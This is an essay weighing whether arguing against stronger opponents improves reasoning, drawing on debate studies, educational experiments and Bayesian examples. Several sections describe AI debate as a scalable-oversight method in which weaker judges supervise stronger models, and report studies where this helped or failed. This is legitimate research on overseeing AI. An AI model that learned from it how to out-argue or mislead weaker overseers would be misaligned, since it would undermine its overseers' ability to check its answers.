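# Does debating stronger opponents improve reasoning? The case for and against, in people and in AI

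## What it means to debate a stronger opponent

Debating a stronger opponent means arguing a question against someone who knows more about the subject, argues more skilfully, or both. People often recommend it as a way to reason better, by analogy with chess, where ambitious players look for opponents who can beat them. Critics reply that debate rewards winning, so practice may make people more persuasive without making them right more often. AI researchers face a version of the same problem. Since 2018 they have studied debates between two capable AI systems before a less capable judge, hoping the exchange will help the judge reach the right answer.

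Suppose a student argues about trade policy with an economist every week for a year, and loses every time. Whether the student reasons better by the end depends on what one measures. The student may have gained arguing skill, which is the ability to build, attack and defend arguments whatever their conclusion. The student may also have gained knowledge, such as what a tariff is, who ends up paying it, and what happened when governments raised one. Neither gain guarantees accuracy, which is how often the student's beliefs are true. A fourth measure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 70% confidence turn out to be true.

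Accuracy and calibration can change separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that the student starts with ten beliefs about trade, six of them true, and is 90% sure of each. A year of defeats changes none of the beliefs but lowers the student's confidence in each to 60%. The student is no more accurate but is now perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the beliefs are true. The Brier score, a standard measure that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), improves from 0.33 to 0.24, where lower is better. It would also have improved if the student had replaced some false beliefs with true ones, so we can't tell from a better Brier score alone which change occurred.

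A student could just as easily pick up the economist's favourite debating tactics and use them to defend the four false beliefs against everybody else. Another student might adopt whatever the economist thinks. That student's accuracy would then depend on the economist's, and their skill at arguing need not change at all.

A similar split appears among real debaters. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating tournaments. They asked how likely certain facts were to be true and how likely each side was to win the same debate in other rooms. Debaters' answers to both questions were biased towards the side they had to argue. More experienced and more successful debaters showed less bias about the facts, but no less about their side's chances of winning. Experience was not randomly assigned, so this pattern may reflect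 who stays in debating more than what debating teaches.

### Knowing more and arguing better

An opponent can be stronger because they know more about the subject or because they are better at debating. A student who debates trade with an economist can learn facts and have errors corrected, even if the economist is a poor debater. A champion debater who knows almost nothing about trade can still show the student where an argument has a hole, but can also win with a false claim that the student fails to catch. Losing to someone who knows the subject is at least some evidence that the student's view is wrong, whereas losing to a better debater is mostly evidence of the opponent's debating skill.

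"Knows more" can mean two things. One party may have information the other lacks, such as a document the other has not read, or may be better at working out what follows from information they both have. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the first kind of gap is a poor stand-in for the second, and that many favourable results in AI debate come from experiments that withheld information from the judge.

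Researchers can measure some of these abilities separately in AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and also played a critic, which agreed or disagreed with that solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In all five pairings, the stronger model solved more problems on its own than the judge did, but adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in only three. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

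The pattern rests on only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Still, it suggests that "stronger" shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. A model can be better at solving problems without being better at spotting wrong solutions, and in these experiments it was the ability to spot wrong solutions that predicted whether the judge gained.

### Arguing to win and arguing to find out

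The purpose of the argument also matters. *Deliberation versus Dispute* (Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert, 2009) distinguishes dispute, in which people defend a conclusion by undermining the alternatives, from deliberation, in which they reach a conclusion by comparing them. Someone trying to persuade can only dismiss a good objection or concede it and change the subject, while someone trying to reach agreement can also adjust their position to fit the objection or abandon the position.

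To test whether this affects learning, the same researchers ran eight class sessions on energy and climate change with about a hundred 12-year-olds in Spain. They paired students who disagreed and told some pairs to persuade each other and the rest to reach consensus. A control group worked alone on the same material. The consensus group then averaged 4.5 out of 10 for the quality of a written argument, against 2.9 for the persuasion group and 1.9 for the control group. The gap between the consensus and persuasion groups was statistically significant. The scores for knowledge of the material were 6.7, 5.3 and 3.7, in the same order. On this measure the consensus group clearly outscored the control group, but its lead over the persuasion group was not significant.

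So the instruction to win seems to have cost these students something in how they argued, and perhaps in what they learned. Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues, in *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, likewise found that pairs seeking consensus produced more of most kinds of argument containing a rebuttal. I would be wrong to call the matter settled, however, if only because *other* classrooms give a more even picture:

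*Persuasion versus deliberation*, a comparison of 168 fourth-graders in five Chinese classes, reports that persuasion and deliberation each had distinct advantages as goals. The partner in these studies was always a classmate, and none of the studies varied the partner's strength or tested whether the students' beliefs became more accurate or better calibrated.

A similar contrast exists in AI. Jiang and colleagues took 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Weaker models acting as judges chose correctly 49.2% of the time when each strong model had to defend its original answer to the end. They chose correctly 62.1% of the time when the strong models looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers. But once the two strong models agreed, the judge almost always accepted their answer, so the improvement came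 from the strong models correcting each other, not from better reasoning by the judge. With more capable judges, accuracy was about three points higher when the strong models had to defend their original answers.

### How competitive debate works

Organised debating is the most familiar setting for practising arguing to win. In British Parliamentary debate, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two compete, with two teams on each side of a motion. The organisers assign sides at random and announce the motion 15 minutes before the start. During that time, partners may confer only with each other and may not look anything up online. Each speaker gets seven minutes, and the judges then rank the teams from first to fourth.

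Judges rank teams by how persuasive they are. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), in a text that predates a major overhaul in 2021, a judge takes the position of an "ordinary intelligent voter", who reads newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge and no settled view on the motion. Teams earn nothing for style alone. They have to give plausible reasons, and wildly implausible claims count for little. Judges who are experts on the subject must set that expertise aside, so a false but plausible claim can help a team win unless an opponent exposes it. Because teams don't choose their sides, a win shows that one team argued better on the day, not that its side of the motion is correct. WUDC last updated the manual for its 2026 championship.

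Tournament rules also affect how strong a debater's opponents are. *Procedures for Power-Pairing at the World Schools Debating Championships* (2025) describes how national school teams are paired. Organisers fix the first two rounds in advance, using results from the previous three years. From the third round to the eighth, they group teams by number of wins and, as far as possible, draw each team's opponent from its own group. Within a group, the highest-ranked team meets the lowest-ranked, so some difference in strength remains. A team that keeps losing soon meets other teams that keep losing, whereas the student who faces the same economist every week doesn't get easier opponents. Results from tournaments of this kind therefore mostly concern opponents who are fairly close in strength.

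### When the weaker party is the judge

In AI debate, the weaker party is the judge rather than a debater. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum contest in which two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judge decides which has given the most true and useful information. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways that people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems.

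In their example, two systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, without knowing every argument about every destination. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that a system with the true answer can usually defend it.

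Suppose the first system had changed its answer to Hawaii after hearing about Bali. Under the rules it should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are concerned with fully trained systems that already use the best arguments available. The student arguing with the economist, however, might benefit most from dropping a bad answer for a better one.

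A student who debates a stronger opponent is a contestant who is supposed to learn. In AI debate, the judge is supposed to decide correctly, and the debate can succeed even if the judge remembers nothing about the subject afterward. The debaters don't necessarily face stronger opponents either, because the usual design uses two equally capable systems. So evidence that debate helps a weak judge doesn't show that arguing with experts helps a weak contestant, or the reverse.

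Results may not carry over from one kind of judge to another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates written by a strong AI model about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When weaker AI models judged, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human readers, so they had less room to improve and more room to decline.

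### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can work out what would happen if both sides argued as well as possible. This is useful for understanding AI systems trained to debate, but it doesn't cover a student facing an opponent who argues much better. Even for AI, Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether people are good enough judges.

Experiments that randomly assign partners or instructions can isolate the cause of a later difference, but they are usually short and narrow in scope. Felton and colleagues tested their students at the end of the eighth session, on the topic they had just been discussing, which leaves open whether the gains would last or transfer to other topics.

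Records of debate programmes and tournaments cover years of real practice, but students choose whether to join and whether to stay. Where organisers match teams with similar records, the debaters who have met the strongest opponents are also largely those who were already winning, so a simple comparison would credit the opponents with ability that the debaters brought with them. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided these selection problems by assigning sides at random, but this shows only how arguing for a position affects belief in it, not the effect of facing a stronger opponent.

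AI studies can use questions with known answers and repeat debates almost without limit. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges. But researchers usually record only whether the judge got the debated question right, not whether the judge would do better on the next one. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this in people by asking them, after the debate, a related question that the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but chance could easily produce a rise of that size (p = 1.0).

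## The arguments for and against seeking stronger opponents

### Why people need other people's objections

The case for stronger opponents rests on how hard it is to find the faults in one's own views. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a question know little even of that. Their reasons may be good and unrefuted, but if they can't refute the other side's reasons, or have never heard them, they have no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgment.

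Mill argued that people need to hear objections "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from a teacher who describes the other side's arguments and then refutes them. If a true opinion has no living opponents, he thought its holders should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think of. His example was the Roman orator Cicero, who said that he studied his adversary's case at least as closely as his own. Cicero did so to win in court, but Mill recommended the habit to anyone who studies a subject to find the truth.

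Mill exempted mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side, so a student can learn a proof without ever meeting someone who denies the theorem. In this part of the chapter he also assumed that the received opinion is true, and asked only how well people hold it. Someone who already believes a true thing can't become more accurate about it, so the benefit he described is understanding why it is true, which may make the person less likely to drop it at the first clever objection. He wanted opponents who believe their position and argue hard for it, and even the best available debater may not meet both conditions. A university debater assigned to defend free trade, for example, may argue hard without believing in it.

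The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have offered an explanation of why people reason badly alone. Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, summarises their argumentative theory as the claim that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments, not to find out about the world. According to the theory, people are lazy when they produce arguments. They settle for the first plausible reason for what they already think, because they can improve it if a listener objects. They are more demanding about other people's arguments, since anyone who accepts bad ones is easy to exploit. If that's right, a person reasoning alone has nobody to object to their weak arguments. An opponent challenges them, and one who knows more or argues better does so more thoroughly.

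Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, commented on Ngo's post that the evolutionary claim "seems obviously false". He argued that better arguments are useless until they can sway somebody, so the capacity to respond to arguments must have evolved first and needs some other explanation. The practical advice to seek stronger opponents depends only on the claim about how people reason today, which psychologists can test without settling how reasoning evolved.

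The usual authority on learning from someone better is Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s. He described a "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer. He thought teaching works best when it targets that gap. Experimenters have since tested the idea by varying the partner's ability. But Vygotsky had in mind a partner who helps the learner, and knowing more isn't enough. An economist gives a student this kind of help by explaining why a tariff can raise prices at home, but not by producing a figure the student can't answer and then moving on. The idea also implies that a partner can be too far ahead, because some tasks are beyond a learner even with help.

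Debating weak opponents may do harm by creating false confidence. *The hazards of arguing against bad takes* begins with a man who had defended the same position for ten years. He told the essay's writer that nobody had ever found a flaw in it, so the writer might as well give up. The writer realised that this would be true even if the man was wrong, because most people have not spent ten years on the subject and tend to raise objections he already has a stock reply to. The essay calls these replies a "dialogue tree" and compares them to the openings that chess players memorise. As the tree grows, fewer opponents get past it, and its owner becomes more confident while thinking less.

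Winning an argument against a weak opponent is little evidence that a belief is true. Suppose a person gives a belief a 50% chance of being true, and that nobody can refute it if it is true. If it is false, a weak opponent finds the flaw 5% of the time and a strong one 60% of the time. The person's confidence should then rise to 51% after surviving an argument with the weak opponent, or to 71% after surviving one with the strong opponent. Surviving arguments with ten weak opponents should raise it only to 63%, assuming each looks for the flaw independently, and if all ten make the same objection, the last nine provide no further evidence.

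### How much stronger the opponent should be

Some writers recommend an equal opponent rather than a stronger one. *Find yourself a Worthy Opponent*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, advises readers who win arguments easily, and often for the wrong reasons, to find somebody "on the same level" who will point out every flaw and is as different from them as possible in ideology and character. Its model is the chavruta, a study partner in the Jewish tradition of learning religious texts in pairs. The two students read a passage aloud, question each other's interpretations and defend their own, sometimes for ten hours a day.

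*Find yourself a Worthy Opponent* quotes a Wikipedia passage that compares stronger, equal and weaker partners. A stronger partner corrects the student and fills in missing knowledge, much as a teacher would. With an equal, the student can't settle a point by seniority and has to prove it. A weaker partner worries over every step, which forces the student to understand the material thoroughly and organize it. Students are usually advised to have one of each. This is teaching lore, and nobody in the post offers data for it, but it does counter the view that weak opponents are useless. A weak opponent who keeps asking "why?" can expose a gap in the student's understanding, though one who keeps repeating the same bad objection won't.

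A reader who had studied this way in Jerusalem for about two months reported that it worked as described until the partners discovered that one of them accepted barely plausible claims if they were uplifting, while the other wanted evidence. They parted on good terms but without much respect for each other's thinking. Two people matched for ability can evidently still disagree about what would settle an argument.

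People who recommend hard opponents often compare arguing to sparring. Rosen (2024), in *Lessons in Truth-Seeking from the World of Martial Arts*, points out that martial artists who never practise against a resisting opponent don't find out which of their techniques work. Some traditional styles kept their reputations until their practitioners fought boxers and wrestlers in mixed martial arts. Rosen thinks ideas need to be tested in the same way, by smart critics or by experiments.

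How much does a sparring partner's strength matter? One can get a rough answer by treating a debate as nothing more than a win or a loss. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and Kumar, Goekjian and Coates (2014), in *Introducing Elo Ratings in British Parliamentary Debating*, proposed the same system for university debaters. Every speaker would start at 1500 points. Winners would take points from losers, and would take more for beating a stronger team. If one side's rating is higher by some gap, the weaker side's chance of winning is

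p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention borrowed from chess. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is highest when the two sides are equally likely to win and close to zero when one side is almost certain to win. Under the Elo formula, the information that a series of results gives about the rating gap is proportional to the number of debates multiplied by p(1 − p), so the student can learn more about where they stand from evenly matched debates than from the same number of lopsided ones. The figures below are calculations from this model, not measurements of real debaters.

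| Rating gap | Weaker side's chance of winning | Variance of the result | Debates that give as much information as 10 between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 10 |
| 200 | 24% | 0.18 | 14 |
| 400 | 9% | 0.08 | 30 |
| 800 | 1% | 0.01 | 255 |

A student can judge their progress from wins and losses almost as well against a moderately stronger opponent as against an equal, but hardly at all against a far stronger one. Suppose a student improves by 200 rating points in a year, which is a lot. The student now beats former equals 76% of the time, so the improvement is hard to miss. But the student's chance of beating an economist who started 800 points ahead has risen only from 1% to 3%. If they debate every week, the student can still expect to lose about 50 times in the following year.

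The same formula implies that beating someone 800 points weaker is as uninformative as losing to someone 800 points stronger. If results were the only feedback, it would be best to find an equally strong opponent, as the LessWrong post recommends.

Arguments offer feedback beyond the result, however. The result gives the student the answer to at most one yes-or-no question, whereas an economist who says "you have assumed that foreign sellers pay the whole tariff" shows the student where the argument failed and what to read about next. This depends on the opponent being willing to explain and the student being able to follow, and the formula includes neither. In organised debating, judges also score speakers as well as ranking the teams, and Kumar and colleagues note that those scores can reflect the quality of a speech and the margin of defeat, which Elo ratings ignore. Their system also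 treats a four-team debate as six separate pairings, so a novice team with no hope of beating the favourites can still learn something from coming third instead of fourth.

### The 85% rule

A well-known result about learning seems to give more exact advice. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) asked how hard practice questions should be for a learner sorting things into two categories, such as odd and even digits. In their model, each question carries a signal of strength Δ, blurred by random noise. The learner's precision, β, rises with practice. The learner errs when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens with probability F(−βΔ), where F gives the share of the noise that falls below a given value.

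Learning is fastest at the difficulty where a small gain in precision removes the most errors. Very easy questions leave few errors to remove, and a little more precision barely helps on nearly impossible ones. The error rate falls by Δ × f(βΔ) per unit of precision, where Δ is how easy the question is, β is the learner's precision, and f is the height of the noise curve. For Gaussian noise, this is largest when βΔ equals 1. The error rate at that point is the share of the noise curve below −1, or 15.87%, so the learner improves fastest when getting about 85% of the questions right.

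Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in computer simulations. A perceptron, a simple neural network, improved fastest at an error rate of about 16%, even though it changes its settings only after a mistake. This fits poorly with the popular idea that people learn only from their defeats. The rule also held for a larger network that learned to classify handwritten digits, where test accuracy varied by around 10% between the best and worst levels of difficulty, and for a model of how monkeys learn to judge the direction of moving dots.

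Debates differ in almost every important way from the tasks the rule was derived for. The derivation assumes two possible answers, one of which is known to be correct, and a learner that improves by gradient descent, making small adjustments that each reduce its error rate. Losing a debate doesn't show that the loser's answer was wrong. A score of 50% is what guessing would get on a two-choice question, but a good speaker can also score 50% in debates against equally good speakers. If a win were counted as a right answer anyway, a debater who wanted to win 85% of the time would have to choose opponents about 300 Elo points *weaker*, contrary to the advice to seek stronger ones.

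Even for the tasks they studied, Wilson and colleagues calculate that the ideal accuracy falls from 85% to 82% or 75% when the noise has a different distribution. In the University of Arizona's *Learning is Optimized When We Fail 15% of the Time*, Wilson connected the work to the idea in education of a "zone of proximal difficulty", which resembles Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development". But Medical Xpress (2019) reports that he stopped short of advising students to aim for a B average, because the team had looked only at simple tasks with clear right and wrong answers.

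The part of the result about change over time is perhaps more useful. In the model, precision grows with the square root of time if the questions get harder as the learner improves. If the difficulty stays fixed, precision eventually grows only with the square root of the *logarithm* of time, which is much slower. Tournaments that pair opponents by record raise the difficulty as a debater improves, and so does self-play, in which an AI model trains against itself or a copy. A student with only one weekly opponent needs that opponent to hold back at first.

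### What people learn by trying to win

Rosen also points out a more basic weakness in the sparring analogy. Beating the opponent counts as success in a fight, but someone can win an argument and still be wrong. Fighters who want to win must train to win, and by the same reasoning people who want the truth must aim at the truth. Someone who also wants to make a political party look good is less likely to find evidence that the party is bad.

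The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, raised this objection to university debating in *Projects I'd like to see* (2017). He wrote that debaters set out to defend a point of view rather than find out what is true, and that rhetoric tends to take precedence over evidence and logic. He suggested that student groups try "anti-debates" instead, in which two people would state their views at the outset and discuss them in public. Judges would score them on the quality and breadth of their arguments, their understanding of the opposing view, whether their confidence suited the evidence, and their willingness to change their minds.

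Anti-debating would be harder to judge than it sounds. Judges would have to know the evidence to decide whether a speaker's confidence fits it, but the world championships tell judges to set aside any expertise. A speaker could also game the last criterion by starting with an extreme view and graciously abandoning it. MacAskill was listing ideas for others to test and did not claim that any particular version was good.

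The Ethics Bowl is an existing format with similar aims. Jonathan Ellis, a philosopher, and Francesca Hovagimian, a law student who had competed in it, promoted the format in a New York Times column that The Salt Lake Tribune carried as *Are school debate competitions bad for our political discourse?* (2019). A team receives a question, such as when the use of military drones is permissible, and defends whatever conclusion its members have reached. The other team and the judges then ask questions and raise problems. If the two teams largely agree, the win goes to the one that explained itself better, listened better and did more for everyone's understanding.

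Ellis and Hovagimian think ordinary school debate does the reverse. Debaters start with an assigned conclusion and work backward to the best arguments for it. They listen closely for points to attack rather than for reasons to change their minds. The column cites the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who complained that school debate puts "the goal of persuasion above the goal of truth". Ellis and Hovagimian suspect that the habit feeds the partisanship of American politics, and they list Richard Nixon, Bill Clinton, Ted Cruz and Elizabeth Warren among the politicians who learned to argue this way.

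Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, replied that debaters argue both sides. A student who defends the legalisation of drugs in one round may have to attack it in the next, and after a season knows that most arguments have weaknesses. Ethics Unwrapped also objected that the column gave no evidence that politicians who debated at school are more biased than those who didn't. It attributed partisanship to self-serving bias, the tendency to gather, interpret and remember information in ways that suit oneself, which affects debaters and everyone else. The complaint about missing evidence is fair, but it applies equally to Ethics Unwrapped, which claimed that debate teaches open-mindedness "in spades" and gave no data on debaters.

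Steiner and Panetta (2021) defended American policy debate against the same column. They argue that a healthy democracy needs people who can devise sophisticated arguments and press them forcefully, and that competition trains people to do this. Ellis and Hovagimian would accept much of that, since they agree that debate rewards verbal and logical ability and that lawyers need to argue for a given side, but they doubt that more of this ability makes public argument any better. The case for the Ethics Bowl also lacks evidence. Vazquez and Prinzing want to measure its effect on students' intellectual and civic virtues, but they were still running a pilot study in April 2022, almost thirty years after the first college competition.

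Debaters within effective altruism have replied to MacAskill that people who have to defend a side come up with arguments that would never have occurred to them as neutral inquirers, so everyone in the room may leave with a fuller picture. They add that someone who has argued for all sorts of odd positions may become more modest about politics. Critics of debating worry that the same experience may lead people to stop trying to decide which side is right, because they can argue equally well for anything. The added modesty improves the calibration of debaters who started out overconfident but worsens it for those who were already well calibrated.

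### What former debaters report

The novelist Sally Rooney was the top-ranked speaker at the European debating championships when she was 22. She seems to have learned something from stronger opponents, judging by *Even if you beat me*, her memoir of that period. She knew almost nothing about world affairs when she began, and she lost most of her debates. She took the defeats cheerfully at first, then tried to bluff, with disastrous results, and eventually started reading the news. She also sat in the audience every week to study the best speakers, and copied their retorts and gestures.

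But a year before Rooney won her title, she drew a motion about the secession of Republika Srpska from Bosnia and Herzegovina in a European quarter-final in Belgrade. She knew almost nothing about Bosnia, and her partner had some handwritten notes. By her own account, they calmly made up the region's history in front of an audience that included Serbian students, and easily reached the semi-finals. The teams they faced had also reached the last rounds of a continental championship, so they must have been skilled at arguing, but the invented history still succeeded. A Serbian history student who had never given a speech might have been a stronger opponent, because they could have recognized that the history was false.

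John Ehrett, a lawyer who won the top speaker award in his category at a national high-school championship, complains in Athwart's *Against Competitive Debate* that he kept arguing to win outside tournaments. At university, he learned to make claims too modest to need much defence and to cite whichever authority would please the reader, such as Hayek in economics or Plato in political theory, so that he could get an A as easily as possible. He says it took years before he could write what he really believed. A commenter on *Find yourself a Worthy Opponent*, with six years of school and university debating, goes further and reports becoming unable to tell rationalising from honest reasoning.

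These are recollections by people who came to dislike what debating had done to them, and contented former debaters have less reason to write such essays. Nobody knows how the same people would have reasoned without debate. Ehrett also says he learned a great deal about policy and government during his debating years, though he wonders whether debate itself was responsible. Still, the accounts agree that debaters may also pick up the tricks from better debaters, which defenders of debate tend to overlook.

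Readers of *Find yourself a Worthy Opponent* disagreed about whether a stronger opponent would make this problem better or worse. One thought that a partner who is good at catching clever arguments only makes people want to hide them better. Another found that other people were much better at spotting errors in the reader's own reasoning, and thought it possible to suppress the urge to compete enough to benefit. Both may be right about different people. Good reasoning requires both the skill of recognising bad arguments and the habit of applying it to one's own beliefs. Debating a tough opponent gives plenty of practice at the skill. People who already have the skill but never apply it to themselves need the habit instead, and more debating could make them better at defending beliefs they haven't examined.

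The philosopher Ken Boyd observes that a debater who hears a good argument and reasonably changes their mind is counted as having lost. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* describes attempts to avoid this problem at conferences. The organiser's theory was that speakers won't admit mistakes while they are worried about how they look to an audience, so the organiser looked for ways to protect their status and moderated more firmly than usual. In principle, these measures should matter more against stronger opponents, because an outmatched speaker will have more mistakes to admit.

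### When the better arguer is wrong

The objections so far concern people who argue to win. A strong opponent can also persuade someone who wants only the truth to believe something false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding the book obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

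He got out of this by reading other cranks, not because the experts made a clearer case. Each crank had apparently unanswerable evidence for a theory that contradicted the rest. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors and ignore arguments on the subject. He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness. He applies it to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reasoning. But he thinks most people are right to use it more widely, because so many others can out-argue them.

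Alexander justifies the policy with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. What matters is how much more often the evidence would turn up if the belief were true than if it were false. Here the evidence is the fact that an argument has convinced the listener. Take some invented figures. The listener gives a claim a 30% chance of being true. An ordinary speaker's arguments for such claims convince the listener 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Having been convinced, the listener should now believe the claim with probability

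(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

Now let an expert persuader make the case, one who convinces the listener 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

The listener feels convinced in both cases, but in the second the feeling is almost no evidence that the expert is right. If the expert were equally convincing whether right or wrong, the probability would stay at 30%, which is the case Alexander describes. His stated policy of refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person might be right goes a little further than the arithmetic supports, because the listener should adjust the probability slightly unless false arguments are exactly as convincing as true ones.

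The calculation concerns persuasive skill, not knowledge. An economist's sincere belief about tariffs is evidence even before the economist gives a reason for it. Alexander relies on the same kind of evidence when he sides with the professors of archaeology. An opponent who argues for an assigned side doesn't provide this evidence. This supports Mill's insistence on sincere opponents, though he didn't make this argument himself.

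In some debates, the side that argues better may even tend to be the wrong one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Epistemic learned helplessness*, which Alexander posted as Yvain, one commenter says they believe in plate tectonics but have never looked up the evidence. Someone who believes in a shrinking Earth probably has, if only to attack it, so the commenter would expect to lose that argument despite being right. Another argued that sane people seldom adopt an unpopular view without some impressive arguments for it, so the unpopular views one hears defended will tend to sound better than they are. People who seek opponents who can beat them should expect to meet some who argue well for false views.

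The main reply to Alexander in that discussion is that failing to counter an argument is different from understanding it. People who accept whatever they can't answer are open to all kinds of manipulation. It is much harder to fool someone who accepts an argument only after following each step, and who can tell when they have not yet understood it. In the example, suppose the expert leaves the listener without an answer 90% of the time for true claims and 80% for false ones. Suppose also that when the listener works through the steps, the argument holds up 60% of the time for true claims and 20% for false ones. If the argument passes this second test, a listener who waited for it can raise their confidence in the claim to 56% after all, even against the same expert.

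This reply works only for people whose second test is any good. When Alexander examined the arguments over Velikovsky, each round seemed to hold up. Another participant in the Yvain discussion took the whole point to be that most people, on most subjects, should not trust their ability to sort good ideas from bad. Others answered that this is only a statement of ignorance, and that people can learn to judge arguments better. If they can, arguing with people who know more may be one way they learn, and a policy of learned helplessness would cut them off from it. Alexander concedes a similar drawback. He says the people who never learn to ignore strange arguments are more likely to end up as cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

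Mill considered a similar position, that ordinary people needn't be able to expose the fallacies of "an ingenious opponent" so long as somebody can. He answered that the public would still need some assurance that the experts had met every objection, which it could have only if objectors were free to say that the answers were unsatisfactory. This is a strong defence of free discussion, but it leaves open whether any particular person should debate the ingenious opponent. Although *The hazards of arguing against bad takes* warns about weak opponents, it also advises people not to accept a claim just because they can't immediately answer a well-prepared opponent. Its author expects to struggle in an impromptu debate with the best-prepared flat-earther in the world. If the question is worth settling, the paper recommends studying it later at leisure, which takes far less time than the opponent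 spent preparing.

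## Experiments that vary the skill of the partner

Researchers can test the advice directly by giving some students a stronger opponent and others an equal one. They have run three such experiments with American students of about middle-school age, and Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist at Columbia University, co-wrote or supervised all three studies. Each used a version of Argue With Me, a curriculum by Kuhn and her colleagues in which students debate a social issue by typing to other students who disagree with them. Because the students couldn't see who was typing, the researchers could secretly replace some of the opponents with adults.

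### A school year of arguing with adults

*Learning to argue via apprenticeship* (Papathomas and Kuhn, 2017) reported the longest of the three experiments, which *Expert Modeling in Argumentive Discourse* (Papathomas, 2016) had already described in detail. The participants were 48 sixth-graders at a New York City public school where 92% of students qualified for reduced-price lunches. A randomly chosen half argued only with classmates, while the rest argued with both classmates and adults.

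Over the year the students debated four topics, including whether people should be free to sell a kidney. They worked in pairs, and each pair had six typed dialogues per topic with pairs on the other side. On the first topic everyone argued only with classmates. On the other three, an adult (Papathomas or another doctoral student) secretly replaced the opposing pair in every second dialogue for the 24 students in the adult group, for a total of nine dialogues with an adult. Papathomas analysed only the dialogues between classmates, so students who argued well against an adult but went back to their old way of arguing with classmates would have shown no gain.

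To measure the quality of the arguments, Papathomas split each dialogue into single points and classified each by how it responded to what the opponent had just said. The weakest kind of counterargument, an alternative, makes a new argument for one's own side without answering the opponent's. A critique attacks the opponent's conclusion. If someone says that execution stops criminals from committing more crimes, a critique could be that prison would stop them too. Undermining attacks the reasoning behind the conclusion. For example, one student replied "Being a criminal doesn't mean you cant get better" to the claim that criminals won't improve because they are already criminals. Papathomas counted critiques and undermining as advanced and used their share of all on-topic points as the main measure.

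The two groups were nearly identical on the first topic. By the last dialogue on the second, 25% of the adult group's points were advanced, compared with 9% of the other group's, but the difference over the whole topic just missed statistical significance (p = .055). On the third and fourth topics, the difference was large and highly significant. Papathomas and Kuhn describe the benefit as "beginning immediately", which is a generous reading of the second topic's results. The dissertation says the improvement was not immediate.

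Since students changed partners with each topic, Papathomas could compare the beginning and end of the year for only 12 of the 48. Six of them had argued with adults, and their share of advanced points rose from about 12% to 57%. The other six had argued only with classmates, and their share nearly tripled, from about 12% to 34%.

At the end of the year, the students argued one-on-one about capital punishment, a topic they had not prepared. Advanced points made up 52% of the adult group's contributions and 35% of the other group's, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This is the experiment's best evidence that the skill transferred, but the significance test (p = .017) treated the students' scores as independent even though they were answering each other. A student's score depends partly on the opponent, because sweeping claims give the student more chances to undermine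 them. The adult group also argued with the other group throughout the year and may have passed on some of what they had learned, which would make the adults' effect look smaller than it was.

The students' scores are an incomplete measure of their reasoning, because the coding records how a point relates to the previous one but not whether it is true. In one of the capital punishment dialogues, a student argued that criminals can commit more crimes in jail, and the other replied that they might not. Both points counted as critiques, though neither student offered any evidence. A student could raise their score a great deal by learning to answer every claim directly, without getting better at telling which claims to believe.

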